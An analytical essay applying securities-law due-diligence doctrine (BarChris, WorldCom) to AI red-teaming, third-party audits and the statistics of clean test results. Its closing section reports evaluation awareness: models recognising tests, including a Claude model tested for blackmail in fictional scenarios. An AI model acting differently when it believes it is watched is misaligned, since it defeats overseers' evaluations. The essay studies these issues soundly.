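The lawyers in *BarChris* had about two months between the first draft and the sale. In the early 1980s the SEC let large, well-known companies register securities in advance, rely on reports they had already filed, and sell the securities through whichever bank offered the best terms, sometimes within hours. The banks, as underwriters, complained that they would have no time to investigate and that companies would turn to underwriters willing to investigate less. Some people proposed a safe harbour that would have protected underwriters from liability for statements in the earlier reports.

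The SEC refused. Instead it introduced Rule 176 in 1981, a list of circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable. The Code of Federal Regulations lists eight:

- the type of issuer;
- the type of security;
- the type of person whose conduct is in question;
- the office held, if that person is an officer;
- any other relationship with the issuer, if that person is a director;
- reasonable reliance on employees and others whose duties should have given them knowledge of the facts;
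- for an underwriter, the underwriting arrangement, its role and the information available to it;
- for a document filed earlier, whether the person had any responsibility for it at the time.

The rule leaves the weight of each circumstance to the court. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, gives a hint about the type of issuer in *Regulatory Notice 10-22*, its guidance on brokers' similar duty to investigate what they recommend. The notice points out that courts and the SEC expect a more thorough investigation of small, recently founded companies. By the same reasoning, a new kind of model with no history of use would need more testing than a minor update to an old one.

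Time pressure is not on the list. According to Cote, the SEC maintained that it had simplified the paperwork to reduce repetition, not to lighten anyone's duty to investigate. It reminded underwriters that nobody could force them to proceed before they had finished investigating. They could start early by following companies that might later hire them, and they could use quicker methods if these were "equally thorough". In 1998 the SEC said that it had expressly rejected competitive timing and pressure as a consideration.

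One reason for this firmness may be that the SEC was relying on underwriters to make the faster system safe. In the Federal Register (1981), it proposed requiring companies that sell new shares directly into an existing market to use a named underwriter, partly because an underwriter's presence helps keep disclosure accurate and up to date.

Many people in the industry thought the policy unrealistic. According to a 1983 overview kept by the SEC Historical Society, critics warned that the shorter timetable would undermine traditional due diligence. The law professor Donald Langevoort later went further, seeing a strong practical case for freeing underwriters from any duty to inquire, so long as they were not reckless. If a bank gets the job on Monday and sells the bonds on Tuesday, a duty to investigate serves mainly as insurance for investors. Cote acknowledged the criticism but observed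 that calls to change the law implied the duty still existed.

Suppose an AI developer plans six weeks of red teaming but cuts it to nine days because a rival has announced a launch. Under the SEC's reasoning, the rival's launch is no excuse, and the developer's position is weaker than the banks' was. An underwriter chosen at the last minute may never have seen the company's contracts before, whereas a developer has had access to its model since training began. It could have tested early versions and used the last nine days to test whatever had changed. The developer might also argue that automated attacks did six weeks' work in nine days, which is a good argument if it has records showing that the attacks tested for the same kinds of harm as the original plan.

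But Rule 176 applies only to Section 11, and in a negligence case delay is part of the burden in the Hand formula. A court could reasonably distinguish between kinds of delay. If the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, users remain at risk while the developer tests the new one, and a prudent developer might well cut the tests short. If the developer would only lose some sales to the rival, the cost is real but falls mostly on the developer, and a jury may have little sympathy.

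### When an investigation would have found nothing

The banks in *WorldCom* also argued, and expected witnesses to agree, that no amount of due diligence would have uncovered the fraud. Cote responded in a footnote that a bank that did not investigate properly loses the defence, even if a proper investigation would have found nothing. The defence remains available to a bank that investigated properly but missed the fraud.

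This may seem harsh, but nobody can be sure afterwards what an investigation would have found. If a bank could escape liability by arguing that an investigation would have found nothing, it would have less reason to investigate.

The law is less certain under Section 12(a)(2), where the defence is reasonable care. Cote cited one treatise that would excuse a careless seller if care would have made no difference, and another that would still require an underwriter to investigate. She did not choose between them.

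Defendants can still dispute what caused the investors' loss. Those in *BarChris* blamed all of it on the decline of bowling. McLean rejected that as a complete defence and postponed deciding how much of each plaintiff's loss the decline might explain. Such an argument can reduce the damages, but it does not excuse a failure to investigate.

In negligence, the plaintiff must prove that proper testing would probably have prevented the injury. Negligence and securities law can lead to opposite results on the same facts. Suppose a developer sells shares to the public and tells investors in its registration statement that its medical chatbot never reveals the lethal dose of a certain drug. In fact, a rare phrasing draws out the dose about once in every 200,000 conversations about the drug. Neither the bank selling the shares nor a hospital that puts the chatbot on its website tests the claim.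 A patient gets the answer and dies, and the share price falls. Experts agree that a prudent bank or hospital would have run 2,000 test conversations.

If each test conversation is as likely as a real one to include the rare phrase, the chance that the test would have caught the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.01.

A proper test would have found nothing 99 times out of 100. The investors sue the bank under Section 11. If the false claim was material, the bank is liable, because it did not investigate and cannot plead that investigating would have been useless. The patient's family sues the hospital for negligence and loses because, although the hospital was just as careless, they cannot show that the missing test would probably have saved the patient. If both the bank and the hospital had run the 2,000 conversations and found nothing, the hospital would still have won, and the bank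 would have had a good defence.

The family's prospects depend on how much testing was reasonable. If a prudent hospital would have used a program to run 200,000 conversations, the chance of catching the fault rises to about 63 per cent, so testing would more likely than not have caught it. The family also has an advantage that plaintiffs seldom have in other negligence cases. If somebody has kept a copy of the model, an expert can run the missing test after the death and report what it would have found.

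### Verifying or writing down the answers

McLean's objection to Ballard's work suggests judging a red-team record by whether the testers checked what the development team told them or only asked questions and wrote down the answers.

Red teams have an advantage over Ballard because they attack the model itself, and its outputs are an original record in McLean's sense. But their reports also contain statements the testers took on trust. In the drug example, the developer's engineers might tell the red team that a filter blocks questions about dangerous mixtures in every language, that the eleven failures have been fixed, and that the training data contained no patients' records. If the report merely repeats these claims, it resembles the opinion Ballard's firm gave the underwriters, in which the firm wrote that it had received satisfactory answers and had "not otherwise verified" the information.

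The testers could check the first statement in an afternoon by asking about the same mixtures in Spanish and Vietnamese. They could check the second by running fresh variants of the eleven prompts. If they did neither, they were in Grant's position when he failed to read the Talcott agreements. The third statement is harder to check because it might require searching an enormous body of text. McLean did not require an audit, and he did not expect Berardi to read all of the company's correspondence when he had no reason to suspect anything wrong. Prudent testers could probably accept the engineers' word about the training data if they stated clearly in the report that nobody had checked it.

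Interviews are still worth doing. In *Weinberger v. Jackson*, a 1990 case Cote describes, the underwriters won after meeting with a company's managers more than twenty times. But they had also questioned its suppliers, customers and distributors, read its internal plans, and followed up whatever bad news they found. A red team could similarly ask companies using a model what has gone wrong, and compare their answers with the developer's.

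Whether a claim is easily verifiable also depends on the tools available. Stanton would have had to read the contracts one at a time, but a tester with an automated attack program can check a claim about a filter in forty languages overnight. A developer that has such a program will find it hard to justify not using it.

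## Independence: whose testing a defendant may rely on

A hospital that buys a chatbot rarely has its own red team. If a patient's family sues, the hospital's evidence of care may be that someone else tested the model and reported no serious problem. The banks in *WorldCom* made a similar argument. They had done little checking themselves and relied on the work of WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

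### The missing expenses

WorldCom was the world's second-largest telecommunications company. It sold $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001, which was then the largest public debt offering in American history. Its biggest expense was "line costs", mainly the fees it paid other companies to carry its customers' calls and data. WorldCom published the ratio of these costs to its revenue, and a lower ratio suggested a healthier business.

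In April 2001, a few weeks before the second sale, WorldCom staff moved $771 million of line costs out of first-quarter expenses and recorded them as an asset labelled "prepaid capacity". An expense reduces profit at once, but a company can spread the cost of an asset over several years. Senior managers kept shifting line costs this way until early 2002 and hid it from Andersen. Later that year an internal auditor, Eugene Morse, searched the books with a new software tool and found the transfers within hours. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. When it corrected its accounts, net equity of about $50 billion became a deficit of about $20 billion.

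### Four telephone calls

The banks investigated the 2000 sale for nine days. The only written record is a memorandum by their lawyers, which describes one telephone call with Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, and lists the board minutes, public filings and press releases they reviewed. Weil's *Underwriter Due Diligence* (2005), a law firm's article on the case, points out that about six weeks passed between the filing of the registration statement and the sale, so the banks had time to do more.

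By 2001 the banks also had reasons to do more. In February several had lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom. The company had told banks that they could help sell the new bonds only if they also lent it money. There was evidence that several agreed to lend while quietly arranging to reduce their losses if WorldCom defaulted. J.P. Morgan's lead banker on the sale testified that she did not know her bank had downgraded the company.

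The investigation for this much larger sale consisted of a list of written questions, three telephone calls, and a reading of minutes, filings, press releases and a 1998 loan agreement. Sullivan told the banks that he had nothing else material to disclose. Andersen, which joined one of the calls, said it had no accounting concerns.

Before each sale Andersen also sent the banks comfort letters, in which an auditor tells underwriters about figures it has reviewed but not audited. In 2000 Andersen wrote that it knew of no material changes needed to make the first-quarter figures comply with accounting rules. In 2001 it left out that assurance and wrote only that it knew of nothing to suggest that WorldCom had prepared the new figures on a different basis from the audited ones. A J.P. Morgan banker and one of the lawyers noticed the change. A banker at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup,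 thought the change was important to understand, but advised against getting "too vocal" because "WorldCom's a bear to deal with on that subject".

### Audit opinions and comfort letters

The banks asked Cote to rule before trial that they could rely on Andersen's audits of the yearly accounts and its comfort letters on the quarterly ones. She refused both requests, for different reasons.

In an audit, the accountant examines a sample of the evidence behind the accounts and assesses the methods and estimates that management used. She then gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company's position fairly. In a review of quarterly figures, she does not study the company's internal controls, test its records or seek outside evidence for what managers tell her, so she gives no overall opinion and reports only whether she noticed anything that looked wrong. Such a review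 can involve very little work. On Andersen's checklist for its review in early 2000, somebody had ticked both "done" and "N/A" for some tasks, and had left blank the task of reading the draft quarterly report.

Cote set out three conditions that an accountant's opinion must meet before an underwriter can treat it as an expert's statement under Section 11:

- the registration statement reports it;
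- it is an audit opinion;
- the accountant has consented to its inclusion.

Andersen's audit opinions on the yearly accounts counted as an expert's part of the registration statement, but its comfort letters did not, because they were not audit opinions. The SEC had settled the point in 1979 with Rule 436, under which a report on unaudited quarterly figures does not count as an expert's part even if the accountant consents to its use. To encourage accountants to review quarterly figures, the SEC exempted them from Section 11 liability for those reviews. But it said that underwriters and directors could not use the reviews for the reliance defence and would still have to investigate.

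Under that policy, an underwriter may rely on an accountant's work only if the accountant is answerable to investors for it. Otherwise, the underwriter has to check the figures. Justice Lewis Powell gave a similar reason for the reliance defence in a dissent that Cote quotes. He wrote that accountants who fail in their duty should be held responsible, not the people who relied on them in good faith.

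The comfort letters were still "important evidence" of a reasonable investigation, but they could not establish the defence on their own. The banks objected that they would have to hire their own accountants to repeat Andersen's work. Cote replied that they could make many inquiries beyond collecting a letter without auditing the company again.

The audit opinions gave the banks stronger protection, but the banks could not rely on them blindly either. WorldCom had reported that line costs took 43 per cent of its revenue in 1999. The investors calculated that this was significantly lower than the figures for its two closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks argued that the gap was public knowledge, that nobody else had taken it as a sign of fraud, and that only "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem could oblige them to investigate audited figures. Cote rejected that test.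 Underwriters had to apply their own expertise to public facts, and a jury could find that a prudent person would have asked why WorldCom's costs were so low.

### The other rulings and the settlements

The investors won part of their own motion. The banks had conceded that the line costs for the first quarter of 2001 were false, and Cote ruled that the false figures made the 2001 registration statement misleading. She left the other alleged misstatements, including all those in the 2000 registration statement, for trial.

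Cote ruled for the banks on one alleged warning sign: they knew that Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, had borrowed so heavily against his WorldCom shares that a fall in their price could ruin him. She held that this did not oblige the banks to question the audited accounts, because they had no reason to think he would commit fraud.

The banks also won dismissal of eight of the twenty alleged omissions from the 2000 document. One surviving claim was that they should have told buyers about their own conflicts of interest, such as lending to WorldCom and to Ebbers in the hope of winning WorldCom's business. Cote thought that relationships that undermine an underwriter's independent judgment can matter to investors, and left a jury to decide whether these did.

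No jury decided that, or whether the banks' investigation was reasonable. Citigroup had already settled for about $2.6 billion, which also covered claims that its telecommunications analyst had misled shareholders. Bank of America agreed to pay $460.5 million in March 2005. J.P. Morgan settled for $2 billion the day before its trial, according to CNN/Money's *J.P. Morgan and 13 other banks have agreed to pay $6 billion* (2005). Smaller settlements with other defendants brought the total to more than $6.1 billion, including about $5 billion for bondholders, as Fox News' *Judge OKs $6.1B in WorldCom Settlements* reports. The investors' lead lawyer put the bondholders' losses at about $9 billion, and the office of New York's comptroller, who led the suit, put them at $13.3 billion.

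These sums show what the banks thought a trial might cost them, so they are only indirect evidence of what the law requires. The American Lawyer's *Breaking the Banks* (2005) reports that the banks began to settle separately after the ruling, and that J.P. Morgan paid 46 per cent more than it could have settled for ten months earlier. But the ruling was not the only reason, because J.P. Morgan's share of the possible damages grew as other banks settled, and it was the last large defendant left. Some investors had also sued separately, and the magazine CFO quotes the law professor John Coffee as saying that the underwriters must improve their due diligence after "paying twice".

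### What a red-team report resembles

Third-party red-team reports usually read more like comfort letters than audit opinions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give an example of what an outside assessor might conclude after three weeks of querying a model: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Like Andersen's letters, this reports only that nothing came to the assessor's attention. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit in some other fields, and that the assessor accepts most of what the company says without checking it.

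The assessor attacks the model, whereas an accountant writing a comfort letter mostly asks questions. But she would find it hard to give the kind of opinion an auditor gives. A company's accounts for a year contain a finite number of transactions, which the auditor can sample, but nobody can list all the conversations users might have with a chatbot. The assessor could more easily give an opinion on a narrower claim, such as that the developer ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately.

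Suppose an AI developer sells shares and its registration statement quotes an outside report on its model. The underwriters would need the evaluator's consent to treat the report as an expert's statement, and she might refuse because consent could make her liable under Section 11. They would also have to persuade a court that her report was equivalent to an audit opinion, but AI testing has no agreed counterpart to one. Until a court or the SEC recognises a counterpart, a prudent underwriter would treat the report as useful evidence and investigate further.

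A hospital sued for negligence faces no such conditions, and the jury decides how much weight a report deserves. *WorldCom* suggests how the family's lawyer might attack the report. If it gave the chatbot a failure rate on drug questions ten times lower than any comparable product's, the lawyer would ask why the hospital's pharmacists did not question that figure.

### Who tests AI models, and on whose terms

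How much weight a report deserves also depends on who wrote it and on what terms. Developers use their own staff, paid contractors, government institutes and non-profit evaluators. The best-known institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the best-known non-profits include METR, which measures what AI models can do. These are the usual arrangements, though most contracts are confidential and there may be exceptions:

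| Tester | Who sets the scope | Access | Time | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | Potentially everything, including training records | From training until after release | The developer | The developer |
| Paid contractor | The developer, by contract | Usually what an ordinary user sees | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | Largely the developer |
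| Government institute | Agreement with the developer | Sometimes the model's written reasoning and internal documents | Often a period before release | Taxpayers | Agreement with the developer |
| Non-profit evaluator | Agreement with the developer | Usually limited, occasionally deeper | Often a few weeks | Donors, sometimes the developer | Agreement with the developer |

The government institutes don't need the developer's money, so they look the most independent, but they do need its cooperation. Brundage and colleagues, whose survey of the field runs to December 2025, report that participation in outside testing is voluntary and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason not to get "too vocal" about the current one.

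Outside testing has nevertheless produced results. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Outsiders have also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, so each company had an expert examiner, but one that was a competitor and would have its own models tested in return.

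A customer may have trouble finding out which kind of testing took place. Developers publish "system cards", documents that describe a new model and its tests, but these sometimes don't name the outside evaluators and often omit the methods. A hospital that reads only that "external experts" tested the model does not know how long they had, what they could see or whether the developer chose the questions. It would be worse off than the *WorldCom* banks, which had Andersen's letter and could see what was missing from it. The hospital could ask the developer for the full report and the terms of the engagement.

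### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI developer state how much confidence it supports, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, and would benefit if audits became common. Even so, their proposal is the most detailed account of what an AI equivalent of an audit opinion might require.

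| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything concealed | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some access to the model's internal workings; logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
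| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend at least an AAL-1 audit for all the most capable models and want the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. When they wrote, they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

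AAL-2 comes closest to a financial audit. At AAL-1 the auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, but at AAL-2 they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the developer's tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and look for signs that the developer reported only its best results. Like financial auditors, they assume that the sample is representative. A developer's lawyer who wanted a court to treat an outside report as more than a comfort letter would offer a report of this kind.

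Access is only useful if the developer can't use it to steer the result. Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own methods and could widen their inquiry as they learned more. They would run their tests where the developer could not watch, and the developer would promise not to train its models on the auditors' questions without their consent. If the developer withheld information without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse inference. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors would keep a record of its comments. The developer could publish a summary instead of the full report, with a statement from the auditors that the summary was fair.

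The rules would also bar auditors' pay from depending on their findings and bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company. People who moved between auditors and developers would normally have to wait before working on an audit. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that developers not pay their auditors directly, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. None of these rules would help much if the developer could disregard adverse findings, as the bank in *Nomura* could disregard those of its outside loan reviewers.

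Brundage and colleagues argue that such audits would let companies demonstrate reasonable care before an injury rather than argue about it afterward. *WorldCom* suggests this is too optimistic. The banks had clean audit opinions from one of the world's largest accounting firms and still faced a jury trial over whether they should have believed them.

### What accounting has that AI testing lacks

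Accountants need a licence to give an audit opinion and can lose it, but anyone can offer to red-team a model. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect their work and revoke their credentials. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Accreditation would help a hospital that can't judge an evaluator's technical skill.

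Accountants also have agreed standards for how to conduct an audit and how a company should present its accounts, so an investor can understand a one-page opinion without knowing each step the auditor took. AI evaluators have begun to write standards for their own access and independence, but there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for judging a developer's safety work. Two evaluators could test the same model competently and reach opposite conclusions because they applied different criteria.

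The third gap is liability. An accountant whose audit opinion appears in a registration statement must prove that she investigated reasonably or pay for investors' losses. An AI evaluator usually has obligations only to the developer that hired her. Brundage and colleagues worry that too much liability could keep evaluators away from the riskiest models, because evaluators are small compared with the companies they assess and a lawsuit could ruin them. They therefore recommend limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the evaluator liable.

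In Rule 436, the SEC freed accountants from Section 11 liability for their quarterly reviews, but underwriters could not use those reviews for the reliance defence. If a legislature gave AI evaluators similar protection, a court would have good reason to expect more checking from anyone who relied on their reports.

Liability also means little if the evaluator can't pay. By the time the *WorldCom* investors sued, Andersen was collapsing after a criminal conviction over Enron that a court later reversed. According to The American Lawyer, Andersen and WorldCom's former directors and officers together contributed only about $126 million to the settlements. An evaluator with thirty employees could contribute far less unless it carried insurance.

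### The case for insiders

A developer could object that this undervalues its own staff, who know how the engineers trained the model and which weaknesses earlier versions had. They can test it for months and examine its internal workings, while an outsider may spend much of a three-week engagement learning what the staff already know. If the aim is to prevent injuries, the developer might do better to spend $500,000 on more in-house testers than on an outside report.

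*WorldCom* offers some support for this. An employee with access to the books found in hours what Andersen and the banks had missed. But other employees had been in a position to know for a year. On 20 April 2001 an internal report gave the company's capital spending for the quarter as $1.691 billion. Six days later WorldCom told the public that the figure was $544 million higher. When a similar report circulated the following year, one of the conspirators e-mailed a colleague, "Where do I sign my confession?" An internal audit that ended in about January 2002 had also examined capital spending and found no fraud.

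Insiders may well find more problems than outsiders, but a court also needs to know whether they looked in the right places and reported what they found. Brundage and colleagues note that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and that members of a close-knit team may not voice their doubts. The problems that the British and American institutes found before release suggest that outsiders can add something even with limited access. The developer also partly controls what outsiders can find. If it gives an evaluator only three weeks and the access of an ordinary user, it has little basis for complaining that she missed what its own engineers could see.

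In a negligence case, careful in-house tests deserve more weight than a superficial outside report. The developer can make its tests more persuasive by having an outsider repeat a sample of them. If its own staff had run the 400 drug prompts, an outside evaluator could choose forty, run them again and compare her scores with theirs. If the scores matched, that would be good evidence that the staff had reported their results honestly, though it would not show whether the 400 prompts were the right ones to try.

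## Coverage: how much a clean test result shows

Whether the 400 prompts were the right ones to try depends on their coverage, which is how well they represent the harms, users and settings in the developer's claim. Even a well-chosen set of prompts is only a sample, so a clean result, in which the testers see no harmful output, is compatible with a range of true failure rates. This range is easy to calculate.

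### No failures in 520 attempts

Suppose the developer in the drug example fixes the eleven failures, and its testers then try 520 new prompts about dangerous mixtures without getting a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyzes a test of this size because AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts.

Let p be the true failure rate, the chance that the model answers a prompt of this kind harmfully. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is

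(1 − p)^n.

A model that fails an average of once in every thousand tries (p = 0.001) would pass a test of n = 520 tries 59.4 per cent of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 520 trials the bound is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the 3/n shortcut in a medical journal in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation had no complications.

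| True failure rate | Harmful answers per million relevant requests | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 174 | About 5,700 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% |

The relevant requests here are questions about dangerous mixtures, which may be a small share of what the chatbot receives.

The failure rate may be far lower than the bound, so a plaintiff's lawyer who put 0.57 per cent into the Hand formula as the probability of harm could overstate the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a figure chosen to be cautious can mislead when used in a later calculation or decision. It recommends using everything known about the risk, which for a chatbot would include its record with real users.

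### Prompts that could not fail and failures nobody counted

When a trial reports no side effects, medical reviewers ask how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a red-team record, asking about thoroughness means asking about the prompts and the scoring.

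A prompt counts towards n only if a harmful answer to it was possible. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. If half of the developer's 520 drug prompts were as harmless as the dating requests, n would fall to 260 and the upper bound would double to about 1.15 per cent.

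Scoring also affects the result. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft show that the measured failure rate depends on how often the judge (the person or program that scores the outputs) catches harmful answers and how often it flags safe ones. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. In the drug example, if the judge caught only 60 per cent of harmful answers and never flagged a safe one, the bound on the true rate would rise from 0.57 to 0.96 per cent.

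The number of attempts per prompt can change the result even more. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported an 89 per cent success rate for one attack and 31 per cent for another. The first attack had 392 attempts at each prompt and the second had one. If a prompt works one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98 per cent. A developer that claims its fix reduced the attack success rate therefore has to show that the testers made the same number of attempts at each prompt before and after the fix.

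*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testers can miss by trying each request only once. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least once to 74 per cent when they took 10,000 answers to each. A hospital's patients will together ask a common question many times, so some may get the rare harmful answer.

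The prompts also have to resemble what users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. In the drug example, the 520 clever attacks could leave out a confused patient who misspells both drug names, so the bound would not apply to her.

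### Near-duplicate prompts

Testers often write a few dozen templates and produce the rest of their prompts by changing a word or two. Once a model has refused "Can I take these together?", its refusal of "Is it OK to take these together?" adds little evidence. Because these trials are not independent, the number of trials, n, overstates the strength of the evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

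1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family of near-duplicates and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound rises to about 2 per cent, or 20,000 harmful answers per million relevant requests. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence where it is large.

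The testers can't estimate ρ from a clean run because every result is the same, so they would have to use earlier rounds. If all eleven original failures came from two families of prompts, ρ is probably high.

A large published figure can need the same correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour. These came from about 2,100 scenarios, because two AI investigators each ran the scenarios that involved only conversation. If both investigators always got the same result, the second run would add nothing. They probably didn't, so the effective number of tests is somewhere between the two figures.

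### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean result should change a judge's mind, which an upper bound doesn't show. The ratio is the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the chance of the same result if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and ratios closer to zero are stronger evidence of safety.

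Suppose the drug chatbot fails either once in 1,000 questions, which the developer considers unsafe, or once in 2,000, which it would accept. The chance of a clean run of 520 questions is 59 per cent in the first case and 77 per cent in the second, so the ratio is 0.77. A judge who first thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the unsafe rate at about 44 per cent. If the two rates were instead 1 per cent and half a per cent, the same run would give a ratio of 0.07 and lower the judge's estimate for the unsafe rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. The test therefore provides strong evidence about common failures but little about rare ones.

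Kaur then asks how rare a failure must be before no affordable benchmark can help. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and a result is useful only if it at least halves the odds that the model is unsafe, the limit is a failure rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

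Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and APIsec sells security testing, so the company might gain if courts and regulators expected more testing. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which Kaur describes as elementary, but the assumptions deserve more scrutiny. Kaur assumed the failure rates, since developers publish few of them, and chose the limit of 100,000 prompts. If automated testing could supply ten million independent prompts, the boundary would fall to about one failure in seven million. However, if a program generated those prompts from a few thousand templates, they would not all be independent.

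*Comparison requires valid measurement* independently supports the caution in Kaur's paper about attack success rates, but it deals with comparisons between systems or attacks and does not calculate how much a clean result proves. It also acknowledges that much red teaming is meant only to find examples of harmful output, not to measure anything.

### When a hundred prompts are one trial

When an expert adjusts each prompt based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because they all depend on the same person's ideas. If the expert never thinks to ask in Vietnamese, all hundred prompts will miss a weakness in Vietnamese. A second trial requires another tester, or at least a fresh start, with nothing carried over from the first.

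One campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If she fails to break this model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in a thousand.

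Suppose that the tester's method breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it is a trick that makes almost any model produce text that the judge marks as harmful. She will fail one time in ten against either kind, so the ratio of the two failure rates is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and her failure to break this model is no evidence that it is acceptable. A court therefore needs to know how often a red team's method breaks acceptable models as well as unsafe ones, and a developer that advertises only how well the method works against other models has not provided both rates.

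Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a method breaks unsafe models, testers need a model they know is unsafe. In the drug example, the developer has the version from before the fix. If new testers who have not seen the file find the weakness in the old version nine times out of ten and never find it in the new one, that is good evidence that the fix worked. The other percentage is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

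### Reaching rarer failures

Some researchers are trying to measure failures too rare for ordinary testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One in 100,000 is close to Kaur's boundary.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need ten to twenty times as many samples. The method in *Weighted Ensemble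 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not use an altered model. It concentrates sampling on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards harm.

These methods weaken a developer's argument that nobody could have measured a rare failure. A hospital that sees only the chatbot's answers may still be able to make that argument, because it can't alter the model's internal activity. Coverage also remains a problem, because Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for one wording at a time, and they found that innocent rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. They had some success predicting the risk of untested questions, but the tested questions still have to resemble the ones users will ask.

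### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Signs of it may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

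Developers' own reports have included such findings since at least 2025. In October of that year, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail or attempt murder in fictional situations. The company explained in the system card that the model's responses often mentioned being in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the prompts were variants of only three scenarios, the company expected that the model also recognised the test when its responses didn't mention it. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, detected 58 per cent of test situations, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.1.

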